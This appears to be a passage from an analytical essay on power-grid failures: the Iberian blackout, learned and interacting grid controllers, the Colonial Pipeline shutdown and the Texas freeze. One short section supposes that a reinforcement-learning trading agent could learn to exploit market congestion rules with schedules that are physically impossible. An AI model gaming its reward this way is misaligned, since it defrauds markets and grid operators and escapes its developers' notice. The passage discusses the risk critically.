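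Customers' equipment can also react together. On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia, and repeated automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC's review found that about 60 data centres switched to backup supplies, which removed some 1,500 megawatts of demand. The protection at many of them counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the load to backup until staff switched it back by hand. The lost demand made frequency and voltage rise, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring the voltage down. The data centres and their suppliers could have looked up the counting rule, but it was in private equipment that grid operators did not control and apparently had not modelled. NERC published the case as a warning to the industry, and a lasting correction depends on data-centre owners changing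 their settings.

### How the Iberian blackout unfolded

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, a loss of about 31,500 megawatts of demand according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel, which issued a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the findings, calls the event the first blackout on the European grid caused by excessive voltage.

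Lines that carry too little power can cause high voltage. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much but produces about as much as before, and the surplus raises the voltage.

At 12:03, half an hour before the blackout, voltage, frequency and power flows in Iberia began to oscillate about once every 1.6 seconds. This lasted five minutes, and investigators traced it to inverter controls in southern Spain. A second, different oscillation began at 12:19 and lasted three minutes. Generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a pattern European operators know well.

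Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, describes how the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, responded:

- It reconnected ten transmission lines, which strengthened the network but left less current on each line.
- It reduced exports to France, so that less power flowed across Spain.
- It disconnected some reactors, which absorb reactive power, because higher voltage helps to damp oscillations.
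- It switched the direct-current link with France to a constant power flow. This had no direct effect on voltage, but Spain then kept exporting power while its own supply was collapsing.

The oscillations stopped. The first three measures also raised the voltage, though at 12:32 it was still within limits.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller ones lose another 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect. |
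| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants producing 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding starts. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
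| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects and the separation is complete. |

After the Granada transformer tripped, 19 seconds passed before the next large loss, and another followed about one second later. An operator might have responded within the 19 seconds if the necessary equipment had been automatic or already on standby, but no operator could have responded within the one second between the later losses.

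Cutting demand early enough would have prevented the 2003 Ohio blackout. In Iberia, load shedding worked as designed but pushed the voltage higher, because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and the lines that supplied them now carried less power. According to Bialek, the investigators found that the grid would have collapsed even without the load shedding.

### Why fixed power factor mattered

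Most solar and wind plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output:

Q = P × tan φ.

P is the plant's output, Q is the reactive power it absorbs, and φ is a fixed angle. At an illustrative power factor of 0.98, tan φ is about 0.2, so plants producing 500 megawatts absorb about 100 megavars of reactive power. If their output falls to zero, they stop absorbing it and the voltage nearby rises. The formula does not include voltage, so the plants do not correct the rise.

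A plant in voltage-control mode instead absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises above a set-point. The inverters in modern solar and wind plants can do this. Portugal uses plants larger than one megawatt for voltage control, and no generators there disconnected before 12:33:18. But Portugal also keeps its 400,000-volt network below 420,000 volts, while Spain allowed up to 435,000, so comparing the two countries doesn't isolate the effect of voltage-control mode.

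The fixed power factor combined with overvoltage protection to form a feedback loop:

1. The voltage at a plant rises past its protection threshold, and the plant disconnects.
2. The plant stops absorbing reactive power.
3. The lines that carried its output carry less current and absorb less reactive power as well.
4. The voltage rises at neighbouring plants, and more of them disconnect.

The thresholds left little margin. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, explains that Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age. Some disconnected below that level, and some disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the main network at Granada was at only 417,900 volts when the transformer there tripped. The protection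 measured the transformer's lower-voltage side, where the plants were connected, so a safe reading on the main network did not mean the plants were safe.

### How the investigators ranked the causes

The panel declined to name a single root cause, but it concluded that the key phenomenon was the "non-effectiveness of voltage control" in Spain, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. The best support for this comes from the panel's simulations, which indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with Europe, so the swing equation, which governs how fast frequency falls after a loss of generation, explains little about this blackout.

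Several weaknesses had reduced that margin. Only ten conventional power stations were regulating voltage, few of them in the southwest, where most of the solar and wind plants are. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so stations elsewhere were a poor substitute. Some conventional generators also failed to follow their reactive-power targets as often as the rules required, and Spain had no financial penalty for this. Several appeared to be using the manufacturer's default settings. About 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected at 12:32, but staff had to switch in the rest by hand and ran out of time. In France, by Bialek's account, about half the reactors can connect automatically.

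The oscillations were a lesser, indirect cause of the blackout, because the measures taken against them raised the voltage and left fewer shunt reactors connected. The role of rooftop solar is the least certain part of the account. Power Magazine reports that data from two inverter manufacturers linked the disconnection of small systems to rising voltage, but grid operators could not monitor most of these systems. The panel also did not establish why most of the plants in the third group of disconnections tripped.

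Bialek argues that a deeper cause was Spain's policy, which concentrated on building solar and wind plants and gave too little attention to changing how the grid was controlled. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming solar power itself, because the plants had an ability that went unused.

The Iberian blackout fits Perrow's original definition of a system accident better than the 2003 blackout does. Operators followed an agreed procedure to counter oscillations, which made the grid more vulnerable to high voltage, and their main voltage readings were still within limits a minute before the collapse. Perrow's stricter test, that everyone was trying very hard to be safe, is harder to apply. Spain's markets and competition regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies in April 2026, and Bialek knew of no results by August.

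### What engineers knew beforehand

Spain's fixed power factor was set openly, under a 2014 royal decree, but few people had worked out its consequences. Red Eléctrica took it into account when deciding each day how many conventional stations it needed for voltage control. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control for many years without using that capability. Solar industry associations quoted in pv Europe's *Insufficient voltage control decisive Iberian blackout* say that the law did not allow their plants to take part. Both statements can be true, because a plant may need a capability to connect to the grid and still be barred from using it.

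The protection thresholds were harder to see. A plant's owner could look them up, but the panel learned only afterwards how many departed from the requirements. However, a separate EPRI technical note describes earlier warning signs in Spain, where persistent high voltage caused frequent disconnections. The panel now recommends that grid operators verify the thresholds and investigate every unexpected disconnection, including those on ordinary days.

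Spain changed its operating procedure on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. In October it began authorising renewable plants to control voltage. The panel also wants automatic reactors and the narrower voltage range used in the rest of Europe, but its recommendations are voluntary.

For the seven questions, the baseline in both cases is the conventional power stations that the solar and wind plants replaced.

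| Question | Californian inverters with the 57-hertz setting | Spanish plants with fixed power factor and overvoltage protection |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode link? | Yes: many inverters had the same setting | Yes: one national rule covered most plants |
| New feedback loop? | Little: one shutdown did not cause the next | Yes: each disconnection raised the voltage at other plants |
| Interacting controls? | Partly: some inverters paused for low voltage and then tripped on another protection | Yes: measures against oscillations raised the voltage |
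| Indirect information? | Yes: the inverter inferred the frequency from a distorted wave | Yes: readings on the main network did not show the voltage inside the plants |
| Behaviour nobody understands? | Partly: a replay explained most of the loss, but not all | Partly: the rule was simple, but the cause of many disconnections is still unknown |
| Less time to intervene? | Yes: 10 milliseconds | Yes: voltage control depended on manual switching that took too long |
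| Lost fallback? | No: the rest of the western network made up the loss | Yes: fewer conventional stations were regulating voltage |

### How far the comparison with learned controllers holds

After an accident, a learned controller might be no harder to diagnose than the Californian inverters were. Engineers found that fault by replaying a recording, and they could feed the same recording to a saved copy of a neural network. Before an accident, a written setting is easier to check. An engineer who saw "57 hertz, 10 milliseconds" in a list of settings could have asked what would happen during a short circuit, though apparently nobody did. A network like the one in Jiangsu has no written setting that an engineer could question in this way.

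Machine learning would not have corrected the misreading of NERC's standard either. Developers who believed plants had to disconnect at 57 hertz would have written a reward that penalised staying connected at that frequency, and training would have produced a controller that disconnected the plant. A reviewer could have found the mistake in the reward formula, but probably not in the trained neural network.

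Correcting a learned rule takes more testing than changing a single setting, such as adding a five-second delay, because retraining adjusts numbers throughout a network and may alter its response to situations it previously handled well. Engineers can often avoid retraining by adding an ordinary rule after the network, such as a delay on any command to disconnect. Neither fix would help an inverter whose hardware cannot supply current at low voltage.

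Bialek writes that engineers understand individual inverters well but not the effect of connecting thousands of them. In northern Scotland, where wind farms dominate the grid, voltage oscillations came and went in 2021 for no apparent reason. Learned rules would add to this uncertainty because engineers would also understand the individual inverters less well.

Varying the controllers between sites would have helped in California. One distorted wave reached all the inverters almost simultaneously, so if half of them had used a longer delay, the false frequency reading would have shut down only the other half. In Iberia, each disconnection put more strain on the remaining plants, and variety can make that kind of cascade easier to start.

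Suppose that ten plants are connected to a network at 430,000 volts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2,000. If every plant is set to disconnect at 435,000 volts, all ten stay on. If their thresholds are instead 430,000, 432,000, 434,000 and so on, the first plant disconnects and raises the voltage to the second plant's threshold, and this repeats until all ten have disconnected. If the thresholds start at 430,000 but are 3,000 volts apart, only the first plant disconnects. Varied thresholds stop the cascade only if the gaps between them are larger than the voltage rise from each disconnection, so engineers have to plan the gaps. Training each site's controller separately would produce unplanned differences, and the controllers could still share a weakness if they were all trained in one simulator that omitted phase jumps.

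A learned controller might still have done better than Spain's fixed rule, but so would almost any rule that responds to voltage. The agent in Jiangsu chose new voltage set-points every five minutes, while the Iberian grid collapsed in less than a minute and a half, so regulators inside the plants would have had to provide the fast response, and they need no machine learning.

Grid operators can limit the risk from copied controllers by extending the N-1 rule to software. If 1,000 batteries of 5 megawatts each run the same program, the operator would treat them as a single 5,000-megawatt unit that could fail. It could hold enough reserve for that loss, which would be expensive, or limit each version of the program to 200 batteries, or 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large power station. The limit would work only if the versions differed enough not to fail together, so the operator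 would have to test them against the same recorded disturbances.

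## Several AI-equipped operators on one grid

Copies of one program can fail together, as the Californian inverters did. If every company uses a different program, the programs may interfere with one another. The French competitions did not test for such interference, because each agent controlled its whole simulated grid alone.

Several companies on the same real grid already choose their own AI tools. Utility Dive reports that in New York, National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help free up capacity to connect large customers, and the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. These tools support planning and maintenance, so they have little opportunity to conflict, but controllers that change power flows would have much more.

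### RAND's critical mass

RAND, an American research organisation, says in an article on AI and the grid that performance began to decline as its researchers simulated more grid operators with AI. According to the article, operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The research is a working paper that RAND released without formal peer review. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, give a different explanation for the decline.

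They adapted a 2020 model by other researchers, in which two kinds of operator play a game. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage demand for many customers, decide how much to use. The mismatch M is total demand plus losses, minus generation. A generator that produces P receives

−(aP² + bP) − λ|M|,

where a and b determine its costs and λ is a large penalty. An aggregator receives the benefit of the power it takes, minus the same λ|M|. The score for the whole grid is all the benefits minus all the costs, minus λ|M| once. If an operator raises its own payoff by 10, the score also rises by 10, so nobody in the model can profit at the others' expense.

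Each run has 1,000 turns:

1. The program cuts off some operators at random, to represent communication faults.
2. It picks one operator at random. If that operator is cut off, it repeats its last action.
3. Otherwise the operator chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(Tu), where u is the payoff and T is a constant. With a high T it nearly always takes the best action, and with a low T it chooses more randomly.
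4. All the other operators keep their previous actions.

In the main experiment, operators with AI can choose any possible level of output or demand, while those without it can choose only levels close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each pattern of adoption.

| Operators with the full range of options | Result |
|---|---|
| One generator and one aggregator | The score rises slowly to about −15,000 |
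| Three of each | The score rises faster and stays stable at about −16,000 |
| Six, ten or twelve of each | The score rises faster still, but more runs fall towards a much lower level |
| Six of one kind only | The score rises slowly, with little difference between the two kinds |

In their test of the original model, the lower level was about −4.5 million, 300 times as far below zero as the good results. No run that settled there returned to the upper level.

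This can't be converted to a percentage of operators because the working paper never gives the total number. The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold. One passage describes the fast, stable case as having six operators of each kind with AI, but the description of the experiments gives three. The decline therefore begins either between three and six of each kind or between six and ten. Tapia and colleagues conclude that the grid reaches its best score only when operators with AI are a minority.

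The size of the fall is just as hard to interpret. The score combines costs and benefits with a penalty whose weight the researchers chose, so it can't be converted into megawatts or money. They also graph the runs without reporting how many showed a fall at each level of adoption.

### How far the result depends on the model

Tapia and colleagues blame the range of options open to each operator. An operator that can choose anything will occasionally choose something very bad, and the operators that act next may be unable to compensate because they are the wrong kind, have too little room to adjust, or make mistakes of their own. Operators with few options make only small mistakes, so they act as a buffer.

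The number of options can greatly affect how often an operator makes mistakes. If T is 1 and every poor action is worth 8 less than the best one, an operator is about 3,000 times less likely to choose any particular poor action than the best one. It then makes a mistake about once in 1,500 turns when two poor actions are available, and about once in 31 turns when 100 are. The options in the RAND model are not equally poor, but a wider range similarly gives more opportunities for error and allows larger errors.

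RAND's article attributes the decline to confusion among operators without AI, but the model cannot represent confusion. Every operator calculates the exact payoff of each available action, given what the others are doing, and those without AI just have fewer actions to compare.

The label "AI" is also somewhat arbitrary. In the original model every operator had the full range of options. Tapia and colleagues kept that range for operators with AI and restricted the rest, suggesting that people avoid large changes. But a utility could put the same restriction on a neural network, and a person with a good optimisation program could consider large changes. Because nothing in the simulation learns, it provides little evidence about training.

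Three other advantages of AI are acting more often, losing communication less often and choosing the best action more reliably. None caused a similar decline when tested alone. A developer would probably offer both a wide range of options and fewer mistakes, but the main experiment gave operators with AI only the wide range. Combining the two might move the threshold or remove it.

A further run suggests that the restriction can lower the score. When all operators could choose only nearby levels, the score settled at about −970,000, far below the results with one or three AI operators of each kind. In this model, a few operators with a wide range of options improved the result, but many such operators made it unreliable.

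The starting point is also uncertain, because Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results. They found a second, higher level near zero that its developers had not reported, and they acknowledge that their starting conditions or parameters might explain it. The model also doesn't simulate the failure of overloaded lines, so a fall in the score does not represent a blackout.

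They recommend human oversight and limits on what AI may do. Their simulation is better evidence for limits than for oversight, because the operators without AI only made smaller moves and never supervised the others or blocked an action.

### AI in buildings and wind farms

A separate RAND study produced more encouraging results. van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, used PyPSA, an open-source power-system model. RAND's article describes a simulation of one very cold week in Europe with three applications:

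- Software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent.
- Software that moves demand to cheaper hours barely changed prices, but it raised reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand.
- Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

van Soest and colleagues caution that their method may explain why they found no benefit from applications on the supply side. They also found that combining applications would not necessarily improve energy security in every respect.

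The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. The European study estimates how useful an application is if it works as intended during a hard week. PyPSA is normally used to find the cheapest way to run a whole system. In such a calculation, one program coordinates everything, so separate controllers cannot work against each other. Tapia and colleagues model independent operators, but not on a realistic network. Neither study tests controllers that learned separately and then had to share a grid.

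AI-equipped operators could conflict simply by moving demand to cheaper hours. RAND's example of this shift is a washing machine that waits until evening. Suppose software in a million homes has learned from last year's prices that electricity is cheapest at ten o'clock, and each home starts a one-kilowatt appliance then. Demand jumps by a gigawatt, and ten o'clock may no longer be cheap. If the software in every home retrains on the new prices and switches to midnight, demand will jump at midnight instead.

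### Why separately trained controllers disturb one another

A controller learns how the grid responds to its actions, and that response includes what other controllers do. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the chance that the grid moves from state s to state s′ when controller A takes action a and controller B takes action b. If π(b | s) is the chance that B takes action b in state s, then A learns from

the sum over all b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b).

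When B's developers retrain it, π changes, so the response A learned is then wrong even though the lines and generators have not changed.

Even very simple controllers can have this problem. Suppose the voltage at a substation between two utilities is 2 kilovolts too low, and each utility's controller learned in its own simulator to correct the whole error in one step. Either controller would work alone, but together they raise the voltage by 4 kilovolts, which leaves it 2 kilovolts too high. In the next step they lower it by 4, and the voltage keeps swinging between too low and too high.

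In general, if n controllers each correct a fraction k of the error at the same time, the error at each step is multiplied by

1 − nk.

With k = 1, the error is multiplied at every step by 0 for one controller, −1 for two and −2 for three, so with three it doubles in size each time. The voltage settles only if nk is less than 2.

Training the two controllers together could teach each to correct half the error, so that together they would remove all of it in one step. But if one utility later switched its controller off, the other would still correct only half of the remaining error at each step.

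Only one operator acts per turn in the RAND model, so this kind of overcorrection cannot occur. The model may therefore underestimate the danger of fast controllers that act at the same moment. Its random mistakes may also make slow controllers seem more dangerous than they are when a conventional program checks their actions.

### Ways to reduce the effect

Engineers dealt with this problem long before machine learning. The layers of frequency control act at different speeds, and the area control error keeps two balancing authorities from correcting the same imbalance. A learned controller that replaces one of these rules should preserve this division of work as well as the rule's performance.

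Two of the recent frequency-control methods avoid having controllers operate alongside unfamiliar ones. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient* uses one neural network for all the controllers, and the dissipativity-based method calculates every inverter's command together. Yu and colleagues instead restrict each controller's response curve and prove stability for the controllers in combination.

In each of these studies, one team designed all the controllers. Competing companies would find it harder to coordinate, since they may refuse to share their software and will update it at different times. A restriction like Yu and colleagues' could help if it became a technical standard. Each company could then train its controller privately and show only that it meets the condition. The voltage example indicates that restricting the shape of the curve isn't enough when controllers act in steps or with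 a delay. The standard would also have to limit how strongly each controller responds. That limit depends on how many others respond to the same error, so someone would have to track how many there are.

In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow argues that breaking up concentrations in the power industry would make it less vulnerable with little loss of efficiency, and he gives Microsoft's dominance in operating systems as an example of the danger of uniformity. Having more companies is a good remedy for common-mode failures, but it would also increase the number of separately trained controllers sharing a grid. Tapia and colleagues observe that a decentralised system has no direct way to return to its best state after a bad move, and suggest that a central authority might be able to restore that state by moving several operators at once.

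### Exploiting an automated response

The operators discussed so far have all been trying to keep the grid in balance, but Perrow's Enron example concerns a company that exploited the rules. In 1999, Enron tried to schedule 2,900 megawatts in the California market over a path that could carry only 15 megawatts. The schedule triggered an automated response meant for real congestion. The response worked as its designers intended, but a trader had deliberately created the condition that triggered it.

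Perrow worried that a dishonest programmer could write fraud into intelligent agents like Amin's. With reinforcement learning, nobody would have to write it in. A trading agent rewarded for profit in a simulator that included the market's congestion rules might learn by trial and error that certain impossible schedules are profitable. Its developers might not recognise the trick, particularly if each schedule exceeded the limit only slightly.

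A market operator could have blocked Enron's schedule with a simple check, because the scheduled power was more than 190 times the path's capacity. A series of individually plausible schedules that together provoke an expensive response would be much harder to block. Neither kind of manipulation can occur in the RAND model, because an operator in that model gains only when the whole grid does.

### How interaction differs from opacity

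The table compares separately trained controllers, and one program shared by every company, with operators who use conventional software and consult each other by telephone.

| Question | Separately trained controllers | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode link? | Little, unless the companies use the same supplier or simulator | Yes: one flaw affects every company |
| New feedback loop? | Yes: each responds to changes that the others made | Partly, though training can take it into account |
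| Interacting controls? | Yes: several may correct the same error | Partly: the program can divide the work |
| Indirect information? | Partly: a reading reflects the other controllers' actions as well as the state of the grid | Partly, for the same reason |
| Behaviour nobody understands? | Yes in combination, even if each rule is readable | Depends on the program |
| Less time to intervene? | Yes, where they replace telephone calls | Yes, for the same reason |
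| Lost fallback? | Little: the others can continue if one fails | Yes, unless each company keeps its own system |

When a single controller is opaque, engineers cannot predict its action from its measurements. They can reduce this problem by replacing the neural network with a decision tree, restricting its response curve or testing each action with a power-flow program. These measures would not have helped the two utilities whose controllers corrected the same voltage, because what each utility lacked was knowledge of the other's software. Each controller's rule was simple enough to state in one sentence and would have passed any test that left out the other controller.

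Responsibility is therefore harder to assign. A utility can decline to install a neural network that its engineers don't understand, but it can't stop a neighbouring utility from installing one. New York's utility regulator plans to evaluate the companies' procedures for AI. This could reveal a poorly tested program, but it probably wouldn't reveal that two well-tested programs overcorrect when they act together. Van Soest and colleagues recommend that regulators provide sandboxes, protected settings where companies can try applications before using them on the grid. To find interactions between programs, a sandbox would have to run several companies' programs at once, with realistic delays.

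The number of such tests grows quickly as companies are added. Ten companies make 45 pairs, and each time one of them retrains its controller, nine pairs need testing again. If all ten retrained twice a week, as the Jiangsu team did, they would need 180 tests a week. Testing pairs would still miss some problems. In the voltage example with k = 0.7, any two controllers settle, but adding a third makes the error grow by 10 per cent at each step.

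## The Colonial shutdown and the Texas gas shortage of 2021

A joint test of several companies' controllers can reveal conflicts only within the network it covers. In two American failures in 2021, the trouble came from outside the network. In May, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company stopped its fuel pipeline as a precaution. In February, a freeze in Texas reduced the gas supply to power stations, and the power cuts that followed stopped some of the equipment that supplied the gas. Neither failure involved a learned controller.

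### Five and a half days without the pipeline

Colonial carries petrol, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil from 29 refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. It moves about 100 million gallons (380 million litres) a day, roughly 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast.

The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, got in through an old remote-access connection that the company had not meant to keep in use. They copied data and then ran ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The chief executive's written *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) gives the times of the shutdown and restart. The hearing record *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022) gives the details of the ransom.

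| Date in 2021 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, just before 5:00 | An employee finds a ransom note on the business network |
| 7 May, about 5:55 | Staff begin to stop the pipeline |
| 7 May, 6:10 | Staff confirm that all 5,500 miles (8,900 kilometres) have stopped |
| 7 May, evening | Colonial decides to negotiate |
| 8 May | Colonial pays 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million |
| 12 May, evening | Colonial begins to return all its lines to service |
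| 7 June | The Justice Department announces that it has recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins |

Blount writes that the company stopped the pipeline to keep the ransomware out of the separate network that controls it. A month later, Mandiant, the security firm Colonial had hired, had found no confirmed evidence that the attackers had entered the control network, but its investigation was still under way.

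The operations supervisor in the control centre ordered the shutdown. Colonial allows any employee to halt work that looks unsafe, so the supervisor didn't have to wait for head office.

Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that even a one per cent chance of an intruder in the control network justified stopping the pipeline. This is a demanding claim. Let p be the chance that attackers have reached the control network, D the expected harm if they have and the pipeline keeps running, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

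p × D > C.

With p = 0.01, D has to be more than 100 times C. If C is the cost of five and a half days without the pipeline, few accidents would be bad enough. But the supervisor did not choose a shutdown of that length at six in the morning on 7 May. A stop of a few hours would have cost very little, because customers had fuel in tanks. The cost grew each day until the company could confirm that the control network was clean, which took days by Blount's account.

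### Why the restart took so long

Colonial also needed some of its business computers to run the pipeline. The operations team considered running the whole system by hand, but concluded that repairing those computers would be quicker. Blount didn't say which programs on them were needed. One likely reason is that Colonial has to keep track of whose fuel is where, since it owns none of the fuel it carries and sends different products for different customers through the same pipe.

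The pipeline could run without some business programs. It had been running for almost four weeks by the time of the hearing, and staff were still restoring seven finance systems.

For part of the shutdown, staff could not see the pipeline's condition through the control network, so employees read gauges along the route and reported the results. They kept the pipe under pressure, which made the restart quicker. They also drove more than 29,000 miles, over five times the length of the pipeline, partly because nobody knew at first whether someone had attacked the pipe as well. Colonial had stopped the entire system only once before, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, as a precaution against computer faults.

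It is hard to tell how much the ransom helped. Blount said that the criminals' key worked, though not perfectly, and that he had wanted every tool available. The company also had good backups, but needed days to check them. The Justice Department recovered about 85 per cent of the bitcoins. Tucker and Fox (2021), in *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*, note that the authorities discourage such payments.

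Colonial called the FBI within hours, and the FBI brought in the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, had told the senators he didn't think Colonial would have contacted CISA on its own, which Blount disputed. According to Blount, CISA then passed technical signs of the attack to other companies. Such warnings help against common-mode failures, because other pipeline operators may also have forgotten remote-access connections.

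### Fuel in tanks

At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out of fuel. Blount described people filling garbage bags with petrol and fighting in queues. The lost deliveries were only partly responsible, because panic buying emptied the tanks faster. If S is the stock in tanks, measured in days of normal demand, it lasts

S / (purchases − other supplies) days,

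where purchases and other supplies are fractions of normal daily demand. Suppose the tanks hold three days' demand. With Colonial stopped, other supplies cover 55 per cent of demand, so the stock lasts 3 / (1 − 0.55) = 6.7 days, longer than the shutdown. If drivers buy half as much again as usual, it lasts 3 / (1.5 − 0.55) = 3.2 days. The three days are an invented figure, but the calculation shows that a moderate rise in purchases can use up more than half of the time that the tanks provide.

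Officials could also partly replace the pipeline with trucks by letting drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. Perrow associates this kind of improvisation with loose coupling, and it wouldn't work for a power line.

### The regulator's case

In May 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, accused Colonial of several probable violations of its rules and proposed penalties of $986,400. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports that one violation was a "probable failure to adequately plan and prepare for manual shutdown and restart". PHMSA had inspected the company's control-room procedures between January and November 2020 and told Colonial of the problems shortly afterwards. The company appears to have known about this alleged weakness months before the attack.

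A notice of this kind is an allegation that the company can contest, so it doesn't prove that Colonial broke the rules. The law firm Vinson & Elkins criticised the case in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The firm points out that $846,300 of the proposed penalties concerned manual operation, although PHMSA's main task is to prevent leaks and the shutdown caused none. It suggests that the regulator may have had political aims unrelated to safety.

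The criticism is fair for the shutdown, since a stopped pipeline is usually safer than one that a few tired people are running by telephone. During a restart, however, a valve or pump operated at the wrong moment can send a damaging pressure wave along the pipe, so a plan for restarting by hand helps with safety as well as supply.

Colonial ran small portions of the pipeline manually, some within hours of the attack. Blount said the manual work depended on the last employees who had operated the pipeline that way before it was computerized, and that many of their colleagues had retired or were about to. He told Hawley the company would look into its ability to run the whole system by hand.

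### Why Colonial was not a cascade

Colonial's staff decided to stop every section of the pipeline and did so in about 15 minutes. No pipe burst, and unlike in the 2003 blackout, no part's failure caused another to stop.

They could do this because a pipeline has a safe state in which it delivers nothing, and fuel can sit in the pipe for days. A grid operator who suspects an intruder has no such state to fall back on, since switching off the grid causes the blackout the operator wants to prevent. Restarting a large grid after a total shutdown is also slow and uncertain, because most power stations need outside electricity to start.

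The harm at Colonial came from uncertainty about whether its control network was clean. The company might have restarted the same day if it had been able to disconnect that network, quickly show that it was clean, and run the pipeline without its business computers.

### The Texas freeze

The Texas grid had far less time. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), slides by the federal energy regulator FERC on its joint report with NERC, puts the average loss of generation at 34,000 megawatts for more than two days in the week of 14 February. This was nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand. Operators in Texas and neighbouring states disconnected 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate cut ever made in the United States. In megawatts of load lost, only the blackouts of August 2003 and August 1996 were larger.

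Texas accounted for most of the cuts. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* cites the joint report's figure of 20,000 megawatts and its estimate that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. Mayer Brown's *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021), a law firm's summary of the joint report, reports that the cold affected 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south central states between 8 and 20 February.

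The worst moment came shortly before two in the morning on 15 February, when the frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz, the level at which automatic load shedding starts in Texas. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes before ERCOT's power cuts raised it again. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have disconnected many generators, the frequency would have fallen further, and the whole Texas grid would probably have collapsed.

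Unlike Ohio's operators in 2003, ERCOT's operators knew what was wrong, and they cut about 13 times as much demand as Ohio's would have needed to cut. They prevented a total blackout, but FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) records that the cuts in Texas continued for nearly three consecutive days.

### How gas and electricity failed together

Coal-fired power stations keep a pile of coal on site, and nuclear reactors hold enough fuel for a year or more. Most gas-fired stations burn gas as it arrives, so they have little in reserve beyond the linepack, which is the gas already in the pipes. In February 2021, water in the gas froze at wells and in the small pipes that collect gas from them. Heating demand rose at the same time, and power stations had to compete for the remaining gas.

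Gas producers also need electricity for pumps, processing plants and some compressors. When utilities cut power, they disconnected some of this equipment, often because nobody had told them what it was for. Some gas facilities had joined schemes that pay customers to be disconnected first in an emergency. Disconnecting gas facilities saved a little electricity but later left power stations with less fuel.

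A short calculation shows how such a loop can grow. Suppose operators cut D megawatts of demand. A fraction f of the cut falls on gas equipment, and each megawatt of that equipment supports m megawatts of generation. The cut then removes f × m × D megawatts of generation, which operators have to match with another cut, and so on. If f × m is less than 1, the cuts add up to

D / (1 − f × m).

In an invented example with f = 1 per cent and m = 50, f × m is 0.5 and the total is twice the original cut, so 10,000 megawatts becomes 20,000. If f × m is 1 or more, each cut causes another at least as large, and operators can't catch up. The real loop was slower than the formula implies, because gas remained in the pipes for a time. It made an existing shortage worse but was not the main cause of the crisis. Frozen equipment at the power stations caused more generator outages than fuel shortages did,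 and freezing weather reduced gas production more than power cuts did.

Utilities can break the loop by keeping gas facilities connected, which makes f zero. To do this, they need an accurate list of the facilities and the circuits that supply them. Protecting these circuits makes outages longer for everyone else. Suppose demand is 70,000 megawatts and operators have to cut 20,000. If they can rotate the cuts among all circuits, each circuit is off for about 7 hours a day. If half of the demand is on protected circuits, which also supply hospitals and other essential customers, the remaining circuits are off for about 14 hours a day.

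No single control room could monitor both the electric grid and the gas supply. ERCOT manages the grid, but other companies own the wells and gas pipelines, and a different state agency regulates them. A dispatcher could see that a power station's output was falling without knowing that gas pressure was falling a hundred kilometres away.

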